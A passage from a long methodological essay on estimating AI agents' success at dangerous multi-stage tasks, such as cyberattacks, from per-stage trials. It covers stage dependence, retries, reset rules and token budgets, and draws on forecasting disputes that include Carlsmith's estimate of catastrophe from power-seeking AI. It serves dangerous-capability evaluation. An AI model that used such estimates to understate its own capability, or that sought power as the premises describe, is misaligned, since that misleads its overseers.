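| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.544 | 0.014 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.088 |

The dependence levels give estimates between the two limits for forty failures. Even low dependence makes the end-to-end success rate 3.5 times as high as under independence, and moderate dependence makes it 15 times as high. However small N is, the success rate at a later stage never falls below 1/20 under low dependence or 1/7 under moderate dependence, so multiplying many stages with very small N reduces the result more slowly than it would under independence.

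The numbers 19, 6 and 1 are conventions, and an analyst has to choose a level before using them. Yang and Park (2026) revise the formulas with experimental data in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*. The formulas can also contradict the stage rates. For the wallet task, complete dependence would give an end-to-end success rate of 20 percent, the rate of the first stage, although only 10 percent of runs can pass the third. An evaluator who uses the formulas should therefore cap the result at the Fréchet upper bound.

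As a second safeguard, analysts set a minimum for the joint probability of several errors. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, included a minimum of about 1 in 100,000 in the good practices for human reliability analysis it published in April 2005. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) noted in its own report that the industry had no consensus practice for setting or using minimum values. It proposed values for different accident contexts, ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million.

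The evidence behind these numbers is thin. The guideline for SPAR-H, another method of estimating human error, bases its minimum partly on the rate of cardiac deaths. Some analysts also object that a floor applied everywhere can distort the ranking of risks and doesn't show operators what to improve. For an AI agent, the usual nuclear floor of 1 in 100,000 would often have no effect, because an estimate of 0.00006 is six times higher than that.

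Newer guidance puts more effort into finding the causes of dependence. In the NRC's IDHEAS-DEP method, the analyst first identifies how two errors are related and whether they are independent, completely dependent or somewhere in between. Only the cases in between need a further calculation, which can begin with a quick screening value. EPRI (2026) goes further and splits the joint probability into one part for independent errors, one for known shared causes (such as two actions that follow the same procedure), and a minimum for causes that nobody has identified. EPRI was still working on open review findings in 2026, with support from industry pilots.

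This approach would suit agent evaluations better than a general level of dependence. For the four-stage task, an evaluator might start from the product of 0.00006, add 0.002 for runs in which the agent succeeds at every stage because it is willing to help, and add another 0.0001 for causes the evaluator hasn't thought of. The total is about 0.0022, or 1 in 460, and the product contributes less than 3 percent of it. The two added numbers would be guesses unless the evaluator tested for them, but using the product alone is also a guess, because it implicitly sets both to zero. Stating the numbers would let readers of the safety case see them and argue about them.

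### Is a bound of 9 percent worth reporting?

An upper limit of 9 percent will rarely persuade anyone that an agent is harmless. If the developer tolerates one success in 1,000 runs, both a very weak agent and a moderately dangerous one may fail the test. Banks have had the same problem when estimating how large their combined losses could be, because they may understand each risk separately but not how the risks move together. *Value-at-Risk bounds with two-sided dependence information* (Lux and Rüschendorf, 2017) reports that even bounds improved with partial information tend to be too wide for practical use, especially when there are many risks. The paper proposes limiting the dependence from both sides, which requires data that an evaluator who has recorded no successes doesn't have.

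Bishop and Povyakalo concede that their approach "may appear to be overly-pessimistic", but they argue that the worst case is credible because two components can contain the same fault. Experiments have shown that even programs written separately tend to fail on similar inputs, for example because the programmers shared a flawed specification. The stages of an agent's run have even more in common, since the same model attempts all of them with the same instructions.

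Ferson and colleagues call the idea that analysts can ignore dependence a pernicious myth, and criticise the habit of assuming independence because there are no data. On this view the width of the range is useful, because the reader can see that the forty failures support a limit of 9 percent and that the further reduction to 0.00006 comes from assuming independence. A developer who has tested that assumption can defend the lower figure. Without such a test, the reader has to accept a factor of more than 1,400 on trust, and I would give the lower figure no weight in an inability argument.

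The wide bound can still support an inability argument when one stage is short, unavoidable and nearly impossible for the agent. The end-to-end success rate can't exceed the rate at that stage, however the stages depend on each other. If the agent fails all 3,000 trials of the stage, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its success rate for the whole task is therefore 1 in 1,000. At two minutes per trial, this takes 100 hours of agent time, while 3,000 full runs of two hours each would take 6,000. The evaluator still has to show that the trials start from a fair state and that no route avoids the stage.

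## How many stages, and where the cuts fall

If every factor is a true conditional success rate, the product is the same however finely the evaluator cuts the task. In the 1,000 full runs of the wallet task, 50 of the 200 runs that reached the second stage created a wallet. If 100 of those 200 first opened the wallet program, a cut at that point replaces 50/200 with 100/200 × 50/100, and the product is still 0.005. If two evaluators cut the same task differently and get clearly different products for the same agent, either an assumption behind the multiplication is false or they have too few trials.

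### Forty failures, divided four ways

Having too few trials does the most damage when none of them succeeds. In the table below, an evaluator divides forty trials equally among the stages, and every trial fails. The third column assumes that the stages are independent. The last column also assumes, as the DeepMind team did, that every success rate at a stage was equally likely before the trials.

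| Stages | Failed trials per stage | 97.5 percent upper limit | Expected end-to-end rate, uniform priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.088 | 0.024 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.0078 | 0.0021 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.00006 | 0.000048 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.0000000036 | 0.00000017 |

The worst case for forty failures is again a rate of 0.0881 at every stage, however many stages there are, so the limit for k stages is 0.0881ᵏ. Each extra stage therefore lowers the limit without any extra trials. With ten stages and one failed trial at each, the limit is about 1 in 128,000, whereas ten failed runs of the full task give a limit of 31 percent.

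Part of this drop is justified if the stages are independent, because an agent that fails even short stages is weaker than one that fails only the whole task. An agent with an end-to-end success rate of 1 in 1,000 over eight equal, independent stages would pass each stage 42 percent of the time, and the chance of forty failures in a row would be about 3 in 10 billion. But if every trial fails because the scaffolding cuts off long commands, the forty trials establish only one fact about the agent, and the eight-stage calculation counts it eight times. Repairing the scaffolding may then raise all eight rates together. Without an assumption about dependence, the limit is 0.088 in every row.

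A uniform prior on each stage's success rate lowers the expected end-to-end rate as the number of stages grows. The prior has a mean of 1/2 at each stage, so an evaluator who cuts a task into eight stages expects a success rate of 1 in 256 before running any trials. With twenty stages, the expected rate is below 1 in a million. The prior therefore already accounts for some of the low estimate after ten failures at each of four stages, which is (1/12)⁴, or 1 in 20,736. To start from a uniform belief about the whole task instead, the evaluator can give the negative logarithm of each of the k stage rates a gamma distribution with shape 1/k and scale 1, which makes the product of the rates uniform between 0 and 1. With eight stages, each rate then starts with a mean of about 0.92.

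### What each cut adds

A new cut can change the product even with unlimited trials. One reason is that ability varies between runs. Suppose the agent understands the instructions in half its runs and then always finishes the task. In the other half it finishes one time in 10,000, with the difficulty spread evenly over the stages. The true success rate is just over 50 percent, but multiplying the stages' marginal rates gives 26 percent with two stages, 9 percent with four and 3.5 percent with eight.

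If a run finishes the whole task with probability q, it passes each of k equal stages with probability q^(1/k). As k grows, the product of the marginal rates approaches the geometric mean of q over the runs, which here is √(1 × 0.0001), or 1 percent. The true success rate is the arithmetic mean of q. If the agent refuses the task in some runs, q is zero in those runs and the product falls towards zero as k grows. A cut between two parts of the task raises the product when success at the first part makes success at the second less likely.

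Starting a stage from an expert's files also removes any mistakes the agent would have carried forward, so each cut usually raises the product. If those mistakes would ruin one run in five at each cut, every cut multiplies the estimate by 1.25, and seven cuts make it almost five times too high.

Each added stage trial may also show the agent what to aim for next. If knowing the goal raises every stage's success rate by a fifth, the product roughly doubles with four stages and quadruples with eight. But each added milestone is also another state that a valid solution might skip, which lowers the product.

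### Why a few stages are usually enough

The gain in precision from extra stages soon levels off. In simulations that held the end-to-end rate fixed and made all stages equally hard, Højmark and colleagues found the largest improvement between one stage and two, and eight milestones did nearly as well as sixteen. The exact variance formula gives the same pattern. For an end-to-end rate of 1 in 400 and 100 independent trials per stage, the standard deviation of the product estimate is:

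| Stages | Standard deviation, as a share of the true rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 200 percent |
| 2 | 64 percent |
| 4 | 38 percent |
| 8 | 30 percent |
| 16 | 27 percent |

However many stages the evaluator adds, this figure never falls below 25 percent.

Bias can grow with each added cut. Suppose every cut lowers the expected product by 10 percent. With eight stages, the product is then about half the true rate on average, and this error is larger than the one due to chance. In this example, four stages give roughly the smallest total error. With 1,000 trials per stage, the best number drops to two, because more trials reduce only the chance error. An evaluator who can run more trials is therefore often better off using them on fewer, longer stages.

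### Where to cut

If the number of stages is fixed, the product estimate has the lowest variance when all stages are equally difficult. The variance depends on the product of the terms f(x) = x + (1 − x)/N, one for each stage rate. For two stages with rates x and y,

f(x)f(y) = 1/N² + (1/N)(1 − 1/N)(x + y) + (1 − 1/N)²xy

If a task has two stages with success rates x and y, their product xy is fixed at the end-to-end rate. Only the sum x + y can change, and it is smallest when x and y are equal. In a longer task, the same argument applies to any two stages with different rates.

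Uneven cuts can make the estimate much less precise. Two stages with success rates of 1 in 20 have an end-to-end success rate of 1 in 400, and so do stages with rates of 1 in 200 and 1 in 2. With 100 trials per stage, the estimate from the uneven cut has almost five times the variance. The harder stage also has a 61 percent chance of no successes at all, which would make the estimate zero.

When every trial fails, the evaluator can't compare the stages' success rates and can only choose how to divide the trials among them. If the stages are independent, 40 failures split evenly among four stages put the upper limit on the whole task's success rate at about 1 in 16,600, compared with 1 in 5,800 if 25 are at one stage and five at each of the others. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove for their model that, when very little risk is tolerated, the cheapest test plan divides its trials almost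 equally among the stages that the agent is unlikely to get through within its budget.

In some tasks, most of the difficulty lies in one decision. Suppose there is one working wallet program and many abandoned ones. The agent installs a program in 60 percent of runs, but it picks the working one in only a tenth of those. With the working program, it generates an address half the time. The end-to-end success rate is 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 3 percent. If the first milestone is "wallet software is on the computer", installing any program passes. The expert then sets up the second stage with the working program, and the product is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 percent. This estimate is too high because neither stage tests the choice of program, which comes just before the cut.

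The evaluator can correct this by accepting only the working program at the first milestone, which lowers the first stage's success rate to 6 percent, or by placing the milestone before the choice, so that the agent chooses during the second stage. Either way, one stage contains most of the difficulty. Further cuts won't help much, because an evaluator can't divide a choice that the agent makes in a single step.

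### Merging two stages as a test

Evaluators can check whether a cut has changed the product by removing it.

1. Choose two adjacent stages and multiply their measured rates.
2. Start new trials from the start state of the first, with the combined budget of both.
3. Let the agent continue past the middle milestone without a restart, a message or any other help.
4. Compare the share of these trials that reach the end of the second stage with the product.

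In the running example, the first two stages have success rates of 0.2 and 0.25, so the product is 5 percent. Suppose 12 of 100 merged trials create a wallet. If the true merged rate were also 5 percent, the difference between the two estimates would have a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points, so a gap of seven points is unlikely to be chance. It suggests that runs that succeed at the first stage are more likely to succeed at the second, that the agent can skip the middle milestone, or that the second stage starts from a worse state than the agent reaches on its own. A merged rate well below the product would suggest that the restart or the disclosed goal had helped the agent.

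The merged rate in this example is 2.4 times the product. If the remaining cut had the same effect, the end-to-end rate would be 0.005 × 2.4², or about 2.9 percent. That is only a guess, but it shows how quickly errors can compound across cuts.

A hundred trials can detect only large errors. The evaluator needs more than 5,000 trials of each kind to reliably distinguish a merged rate of 6 percent from a product of 5 percent. The test also works best on easy stages, where errors from dependence may be smaller than on hard ones. If a stage has no successes, the merged trials will probably have none either, and comparing the two zero rates can't show whether the cut causes an error.

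A merged rate close to the product doesn't prove the assumptions, because a helpful restart may cancel the effect of positive dependence. The evaluator can separate these effects with a third set of trials, in which the agent keeps its own work but the evaluator tells it the next goal at the middle milestone. Højmark and colleagues ran the same test with every cut removed, comparing full runs under strict grading with the product.

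### Nate Silver's six stages

Forecasters had the same difficulty with probabilities they judged instead of measured. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. According to the wiki article *Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, Silver listed six stages that Trump had to survive: "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame". He gave Trump at best a 50 percent chance at each, and (1/2)⁶ is about 1.6 percent.

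By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. A 50 percent chance at each of the remaining two would have given him a 25 percent chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets gave him 75 percent. The article argues that Silver's low initial figure may have been reasonable and that his mistake was more likely in the later stages. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chances at the last two should be higher.

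A forecaster can hold both views without contradiction. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a candidate is strong and passes each stage 90 percent of the time, and a 95 percent chance that he is weak and passes each stage 40 percent of the time. His initial chance of passing all six stages is 3 percent. After he has passed four, his chance of passing the last two is 53 percent.

Silver didn't follow his own formula mechanically. Morris (2016), in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*, reports that he still gave Trump 12 or 13 percent in early January, before Iowa and New Hampshire voted, although four remaining stages at 50 percent would have given 6 percent. Silver later explained that the early figures were "subjective odds", not the output of a statistical model, because there was too little historical data to build one. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*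 quotes him admitting that "we basically got the Republican race wrong".

Silver also suggested afterwards that 10 to 12 percent would have been a better starting estimate. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, argued that revising such a number after the event only makes it look rigorous. Wang's own January forecast had relied on polls, which already favoured Trump. One surprising nomination can't show that 2 percent was wrong, since events with that probability sometimes happen. The gap between 25 and 75 percent in March is better evidence against the formula, though it too comes from a single race.

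### The multiple-stage fallacy and a reply

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky used Silver's forecast to illustrate what he called the multiple-stage fallacy. jefftk (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes the three problems he saw. First, people multiply probabilities that aren't conditional on the earlier stages, and even those who know better find it hard to imagine how much a run of successes would change their minds. Second, they overlook other ways to reach the outcome. Third, they prefer moderate probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look unlikely. Yudkowsky added that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages.

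Agent evaluators already face the first two problems, in the form of dependence between stages and unlisted routes. Counting successes in trials removes the third, overly moderate stage estimates, but the uniform prior brings it back by starting every stage at 1/2. Even stage estimates that sound confident can multiply to a small number. A forecaster who never goes above 90 percent for any stage can't give a ten-stage event more than about a 35 percent chance, or a thirty-stage event more than about 4 percent.

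Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should use the method. His other example was a blog post by jefftk, who had estimated the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) would work. jefftk replied that each of his probabilities was conditional on every earlier step having succeeded. He had also looked for other routes, but thought physical revival had less than a 0.1 percent chance of working because the chemicals used to protect the body are so toxic. He accepted the third problem more readily. His first version had so many "other" categories that the chance of failure for other reasons had reached 75 percent, and he had since corrected it.

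In his view, listing the steps makes people think them through and helps them avoid the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect plans to go better than they do. He also said that businesses routinely estimate how many website visitors will become customers by multiplying the success rates of the steps in between, and that these estimates do much better than a single guess, though he gave no figures. But a company can usually measure each step on the people who completed the previous one, so it multiplies conditional rates, as drug developers do. The example is therefore good support for breaking a task into stages, but weaker support for multiplying success rates from fresh trials of each stage.

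### Carlsmith's estimate of AI risk

The dispute returned when Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, split the argument that misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe into six premises. He gave them probabilities of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 percent, each conditional on the previous ones. Their product is about a 5 percent chance of catastrophe by 2070.

Nate Soares, a researcher who thinks the danger is much greater, replied in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He used a shorter, three-premise version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix and gave the premises 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent. He thought even this was probably a bit too low, partly because he had not properly allowed for the multiple-stage fallacy in his quick estimates.

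Carlsmith's total was about 5 percent in both versions. This resembles a merge test, but a weak one, since someone who knows the first total can easily reproduce it. The number of premises can't explain the gap between Carlsmith and Soares, because Carlsmith's 5 percent and Soares's 77 percent are both answers to the three-premise version. Soares took the gap as a sign of significant disagreement about AI and devoted most of his comments to that disagreement.

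A panel of superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, assessed the six premises in 2023. Their median probabilities multiply to about 0.2 percent, but their overall estimate was 1 percent. Some of the difference may come from using medians, since a different forecaster may be in the middle for each premise. The result is consistent with Yudkowsky's warning but doesn't confirm it, because nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth.

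The estimate also depends on which outcome the forecaster breaks into stages. A forecaster who lists six conditions for a catastrophe and gives each 80 percent gets a 26 percent chance of catastrophe. Another who lists six conditions for avoiding one, also at 80 percent each, gets a 26 percent chance of avoiding it, and so a 74 percent chance of catastrophe. Multiplying moderate probabilities makes whichever outcome the forecaster breaks into stages look less likely.

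### How people judge chains of events

Psychologists have found that people often overestimate the probability of a chain of events when they judge it as a whole. In an experiment that Maya Bar-Hillel published in 1973, most participants preferred betting that they would draw a red marble seven times in a row from a bag with 90 percent red marbles, putting each marble back, to betting that they would draw one red marble from a bag with 50 percent. The chance of seven reds in a row was only 48 percent (0.9⁷). Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman later found that 85 percent of participants thought a woman named Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That can't be true, since she would be a bank teller in both cases.

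Splitting an event into parts can change how likely people think it is. In a 1994 study, Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a natural cause. The average answer was 58 percent. When they asked about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the answers added up to 73 percent. Listing the stages of a task also lists ways it can fail, so it may raise people's estimate of the total probability of failure.

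Both effects would make a product of judged probabilities lower than a direct guess. In the marble experiment, multiplication gives the right answer and the direct guess is too high, which supports jefftk's case for listing the steps. The experiment on causes of death supports Yudkowsky's concern that the listing itself distorts the estimate. Neither experiment can show which method would be more accurate for an election or a catastrophe, where nobody knows the true probability.

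Counting successes in trials protects an evaluator from these effects, but someone still has to choose the stages. A developer making an inability argument benefits from a low estimate and may, even unintentionally, choose cuts that produce one. The guarantee that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues derive for clean sheets holds only if the evaluator chooses the stages to test and the number of trials before seeing any results. This prevents a developer from trying several divisions and keeping the lowest estimate, but not from choosing eight stages instead of four at the outset. Also publishing the estimate for a coarser division would show readers how much of the reassurance depends on that choice.

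## Retries, backtracking and the division of the budget

Each stage's success rate depends on its budget. An agent that creates a wallet in 25 percent of ten-minute trials might do so in 60 percent of hour-long trials. A full run has a single budget, so any time the agent doesn't use on the download is left for the wallet and the address. With separate stage trials, the evaluator has to decide how much time each stage gets. That decision changes the product of the stage rates even if the stages are independent and the start states are perfect.

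### One shared budget or several separate ones

Let T₁ to Tₖ be the numbers of attempts that an agent would need to pass each of k stages, and let B be the number it has for the whole task. If a failed attempt costs the agent nothing but the attempt,

end-to-end success rate = P(T₁ + … + Tₖ ≤ B)

Stage trials with budgets b₁ to bₖ estimate a different quantity:

product estimate = P(T₁ ≤ b₁) × … × P(Tₖ ≤ bₖ)

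The same formulas apply to tokens, messages or hours.

Suppose a task has two stages, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1, and the agent has 20 attempts in all. The agent completes the task if at least two of the 20 attempts succeed, which has probability 1 − 0.9²⁰ − 20 × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁹, or 0.61. Multiplying the stage success rates gives (1 − 0.9¹⁰)², or 0.42, if each trial of a stage allows ten attempts, and (1 − 0.9²⁰)², or 0.77, if each trial allows all 20.

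Splitting the budget evenly gives too low an estimate because it counts as a failure any run that needs three attempts at one stage and 14 at the other, although 17 attempts fit the budget. Giving each stage the full budget gives too high an estimate because it counts as a success a run that needs 15 attempts at each stage, which is 30 in total and over budget. If the stages are independent, the errors always go in these directions. A split budget can't give too high a product, because the total stays within B whenever every stage stays within its share. Full budgets can't give too low a product, because no stage can exceed B if the total doesn't.

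Both errors grow quickly with the number of stages. When each attempt succeeds with probability p and Bp is well below 1, the end-to-end success rate is about (Bp)ᵏ/k!. Splitting the budget evenly among the stages gives an estimate of about (Bp/k)ᵏ, and allowing each stage the full budget gives about (Bp)ᵏ.

| Stages | Even split: too low by a factor of | Full budget for every stage: too high by a factor of |
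|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 11 | 24 |
| 8 | 416 | 40,320 |

The factor of k! appears because the agent has to pass the stages in order. There are Bᵏ ways to choose one successful attempt from each of k separate trials of B attempts each, but only about Bᵏ/k! ways to place k ordered successes among the B attempts of a single run.

Changing how the attempts are divided between the stages doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each attempt at the first stage succeeds half the time and each attempt at the second succeeds 5 percent of the time, again with 20 attempts in all. The end-to-end success rate is 60 percent. Multiplying the stage success rates gives 40 percent with ten attempts per stage, and 52 percent with the best split, which is four attempts for the first stage and 16 for the second. In a full run, an agent that passes the first stage early has more attempts left for the second,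 and no split fixed in advance can reproduce this.

An evaluator can correct for this by giving every stage trial the full budget and recording how much of it each successful trial used. The evaluator then pairs every first-stage trial with every second-stage trial and counts the pairs in which both succeeded and their total use stayed within B. In the example with two equal stages, 100 trials of each make 10,000 pairs. On average, both trials succeed in about 7,700 pairs, but only 6,100 of those fit into 20 attempts, which gives the correct success rate of 0.61. The method still assumes that the stages are independent, and failing trials run for longer. Højmark's team avoided the problem by carrying unused messages over from one stage to the next.

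### Going back to repair earlier work

In a full run, an agent can also return to a stage it has already passed. In the running example, half of the 200 successful downloads left a faulty installation, and the agent never created a wallet in those 100 runs. Suppose that in 40 of them the agent works out what is wrong and reinstalls the software properly, and that it then creates a wallet in half of those 40. That adds 20 wallets to the original 50. If the agent again generates an address from one wallet in ten, seven runs in 1,000 complete the task instead of five.

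A stage trial usually gives the agent no chance to make this repair, because its budget covers only the wallet stage and the download is treated as finished. If the trial starts from states the agent reached itself, the product therefore stays at 0.005 when the true rate is 0.007. Starting from an expert's sound installation gives 0.01, because there is nothing to repair. The evaluator could instead start from the agent's own faulty installation, tell the agent that it may redo earlier work, and leave it enough budget to do so.

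Agents can also damage good work by returning to an earlier stage. An agent that fails to create a wallet may wrongly blame the installation and replace it with a worse one. Stage trials that each start from a fresh copy of a good installation exclude this damage, so they overestimate the agent's chances.

Repeated attempts at one stage raise a similar difficulty. If each attempt independently succeeds 10 percent of the time, an agent has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. But suppose that in half the runs the agent settles on an approach that works 20 percent of the time, and in the other half on one that never works. A single attempt still succeeds 10 percent of the time on average, but the chance of success within ten attempts is only 45 percent. An agent that learns from its mistakes does better than the assumption of independence predicts. If its chance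 starts at 10 percent and rises by one percentage point after every failure, it succeeds within ten attempts 79 percent of the time. An evaluator who wants to know how often an agent succeeds within ten attempts should therefore let it make up to ten, rather than extrapolate from the success rate of one.

### What a failure erases

So far, an agent that fails an attempt has lost only that attempt. In some tasks it also loses earlier work. For example, a test environment might delete all files after an error, or a website might end the session and make the user begin again.

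If every failure in the example with 20 attempts returns the agent to the start, it needs two successes in a row. Let aₙ be the probability that n attempts contain no such pair. Either the last attempt failed, or it succeeded directly after a failure, so

aₙ = 0.9 × aₙ₋₁ + 0.09 × aₙ₋₂

Starting from a₀ = a₁ = 1, this gives a₂₀ = 0.84, so the agent completes the task with a probability of about 0.16, compared with 0.61 when it keeps its progress. The even split's estimate of 0.42 is too low when the agent keeps its progress, but more than two and a half times the correct probability when it doesn't.

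Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues work out how such reset rules affect the risk over many attempts. They divide a task's stages into consecutive segments, and a failure returns the agent to the start of its current segment. In what they call full reset, the whole task is one segment, so a failure erases all progress. When every stage is its own segment, the agent only has to repeat the stage it failed. A task that saves progress at some milestones is in between.

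Suppose each attempt succeeds with the same small probability p. The chance of completing k stages within B attempts is then approximately

- Bpᵏ under full reset, if this number is small, because the agent needs k successes in a row and has about B places to begin
- (Bp)ᵏ/k! when the agent keeps its progress, if Bp is small

Suppose a task has four stages, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success per attempt, and the agent gets 100 attempts. Its chance of completing the task is about 1 in 10 billion under full reset, 5 in a billion if the task saves progress only at the halfway point, and 4 in a million if the agent keeps all its progress. Doubling the number of attempts doubles the chance of success under full reset but multiplies it by about 16 when the agent keeps its progress, a difference that matters later for attackers who try repeatedly.

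### A bound on the risk over many attempts

The approximations assume that every attempt is independent. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also derive an upper bound that allows an agent to remember, change its strategy and take advice from a user, as long as three conditions hold:

- The agent moves only as the model describes. It can't skip a stage or finish by another route, and a failure really does erase all progress within the current segment.
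- Every attempt uses one unit of the budget, though the agent may stop early.
- Whatever has happened before, the next attempt succeeds with at most the probability that applies in the evaluator's trials of that stage.

Under full reset, the agent has to complete all k stages in one uninterrupted series of successes. That series can end at attempt k, at attempt k + 1, or at any later attempt up to B, so there are B − k + 1 possible windows for it. By the last condition, the chance that a particular window contains only successes is at most the product of the k success probabilities. Adding up the windows gives

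risk ≤ (B − k + 1) × p₁ × … × pₖ

For the two-stage example, the bound is 19 × 0.01, or 0.19, while the true rate is 0.16. The bound is slightly too high because it leaves out the probability that the other attempts fail.

With several segments, each needs its own uninterrupted series, and the series can't overlap. The B − k attempts beyond the minimum can come before, between or after the successful series. If the number of segments is a, these extra attempts can be distributed in C(B − k + a, a) ways, where C is the binomial coefficient. The table applies this to four stages, each with a success probability of at most 5 percent per attempt, and a budget of 20 attempts.

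| A failure erases | Ways to place the successes | Upper bound on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 17 | 0.011 percent |
| Progress in the current half of the task | 153 | 0.096 percent |
| Only the attempt | 4,845 | 3.0 percent |

The bound gets looser as success becomes more likely. In the last row, the true rate for independent attempts at 5 percent each is 1.6 percent. In the two-stage example with kept progress, the bound is 1.9, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1.

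Multiplying the success probabilities is valid here because the condition on the next attempt applies to every possible history. The earlier agent with a single hidden cause does not meet this condition.

### Which stages deserve the trials

The reset rule also determines which stages are most worth testing. Suppose a task has a segment of three stages followed by a segment of one, and each attempt at a stage succeeds 10 percent of the time. The short segment takes ten attempts on average and the long one about 1,100. With a budget of 100 attempts, the agent is almost certain to get through the short segment if it starts that segment with most of the budget left, but it gets through the long one less than 10 percent of the time. The evaluator should therefore test the three stages of the long segment, because failures at the fourth stage would hardly change the risk estimate.

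Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that if a segment is going from hard to pass to almost certain to be passed as the budget grows, its stages should still get some trials. In the example with one three-stage segment and one single-stage segment, if the budget is twice the average number of attempts the single stage needs, that stage should get about half as many trials as each of the other three.

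The amount of testing needed depends heavily on the reset rule. Suppose an agent may make a million attempts at a four-stage task, and the evaluator wants to show with 97.5 percent confidence that the risk is below 1 in 10,000. Under full reset, about 1,200 failed trials are enough. If the agent keeps its progress, the evaluator needs about 16 million. Doubling the deployment budget doubles the number of trials needed when progress is kept, but adds only about 19 percent under full reset.

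Steps that always succeed reduce the risk under full reset, because repeating them after every failure uses up attempts. Suppose a setup step that never fails is followed by a step that succeeds 1 percent of the time. Twenty attempts give the agent ten chances at the difficult step, so the risk is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 percent. The simple window count would give a bound of 19 percent. In an example with six steps, three of which always succeed, accounting for the attempts used up in this way lowers the number of failed trials required from 78 to 63.

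### What a clean sheet permits

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied their method to the DeepMind team's "Implement paper" task, which had ten failures at each of its four stages. They asked how many attempts an agent could make before the risk of completing the task might exceed 1 percent, at 97.5 percent confidence. An attempt is one try at one stage, so a perfect run takes four attempts.

Under full reset, the bound on the chance of success within B attempts is B − 3 times about 0.00006, the limit that the forty failures set for a single run with independent stages. This bound stays below 1 percent for up to 169 attempts. A computer search over all combinations of stage rates compatible with the forty failures raises that maximum to 185 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the maximum is 10 attempts.

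The next table shows how the limits change with the test record. For full reset, it uses the simple bound that gives 169.

| Failed trials | Tolerated risk | Attempts allowed under full reset | Attempts allowed with kept progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 at each of 4 stages | 1 percent | 169 | 10 |
| 20 at each of 4 stages | 1 percent | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 at each of 4 stages | 1 percent | 37,061 | 37 |
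| 10 at each of 6 stages | 1 percent | 222,455 | 31 |
| 10 at each of 4 stages | 0.1 percent | 19 | 6 |

Running four times as many trials reduces the highest plausible stage rate to about a quarter. Under full reset, this makes the product of four stage rates more than 200 times smaller, and the number of permitted attempts rises by the same factor. With kept progress, the number of permitted attempts rises less than fourfold. Adding two stages has an even larger effect under full reset.

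An evaluator therefore has to know which rule describes the real task. On an ordinary computer, downloaded software is still there after the agent fails to create a wallet, and a working program is still there after the next one crashes. For much of what agents do, the limit of 10 attempts seems more realistic than 185. Users may not reset the computer after every failed trial, even if the evaluator does.

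Both limits also depend on the untested transport assumption that the agent does at least as well from prepared states as it would in deployment. That assumption fails if the agent improves with practice or if a hidden cause links the attempts. The agent that succeeds at everything in 8.8 percent of runs would exceed the 1 percent limit on its first four attempts, regardless of how much progress a failure erased.

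### Compute budgets on a simulated network attack

Evaluators usually limit a real agent's tokens rather than its attempts. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, compared agents' success rates under different token budgets. Models solved about 8 percent of its short cybersecurity tasks only with 10 million tokens or more. Increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering benchmarks by about 25 percent. On a set of healthcare questions, tokens beyond the usual budget made no difference. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

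AISI's "The Last Ones" is a simulated attack on a company's computer network. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who had stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have recorded only failures, no matter how many runs they did.

The division of tokens between runs therefore matters as much as their total. AISI distinguishes between one long run, in which the agent can explore and fix mistakes, and several shorter runs that each start from scratch. In the two-stage example with kept progress, one run of 20 attempts succeeds 61 percent of the time. If the 20 attempts are split into two runs of ten, the chance that at least one run succeeds is 46 percent, and with ten runs of two it is 10 percent. Starting a new run, like a reset, discards the agent's progress, but it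 can still be the better choice if the agent is stuck on a bad approach.

AISI's results also suggest that dividing a task's token budget among its stages in proportion to the work may give each stage too few tokens. Across 78 cybersecurity tasks and 211 software tasks, the fewest tokens with which any agent solved a task grew roughly as a power of the time a skilled person needs, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0. If this also held for the stages of a single task, then with an exponent of 0.7, one of 32 equally long stages would need about 9 percent of the tokens for the whole task, almost three times an equal share. This is only a possibility, because AISI measured separate tasks rather than stages, and individual tasks vary widely around the trend.

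A stage budget that is too small can ruin the whole estimate, because a single stage with no successes makes the product zero. The evaluator can increase the budget until the stage's success rate stops rising. AISI is trying to define minimum budgets for full tasks in a similar way, and it recommends reporting a curve of success against compute instead of a single score. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, frontier models completed cybersecurity tasks about 2 hours long 80 percent of the time. Raising the limit to 50 million tokens increased that length to about 14 hours.

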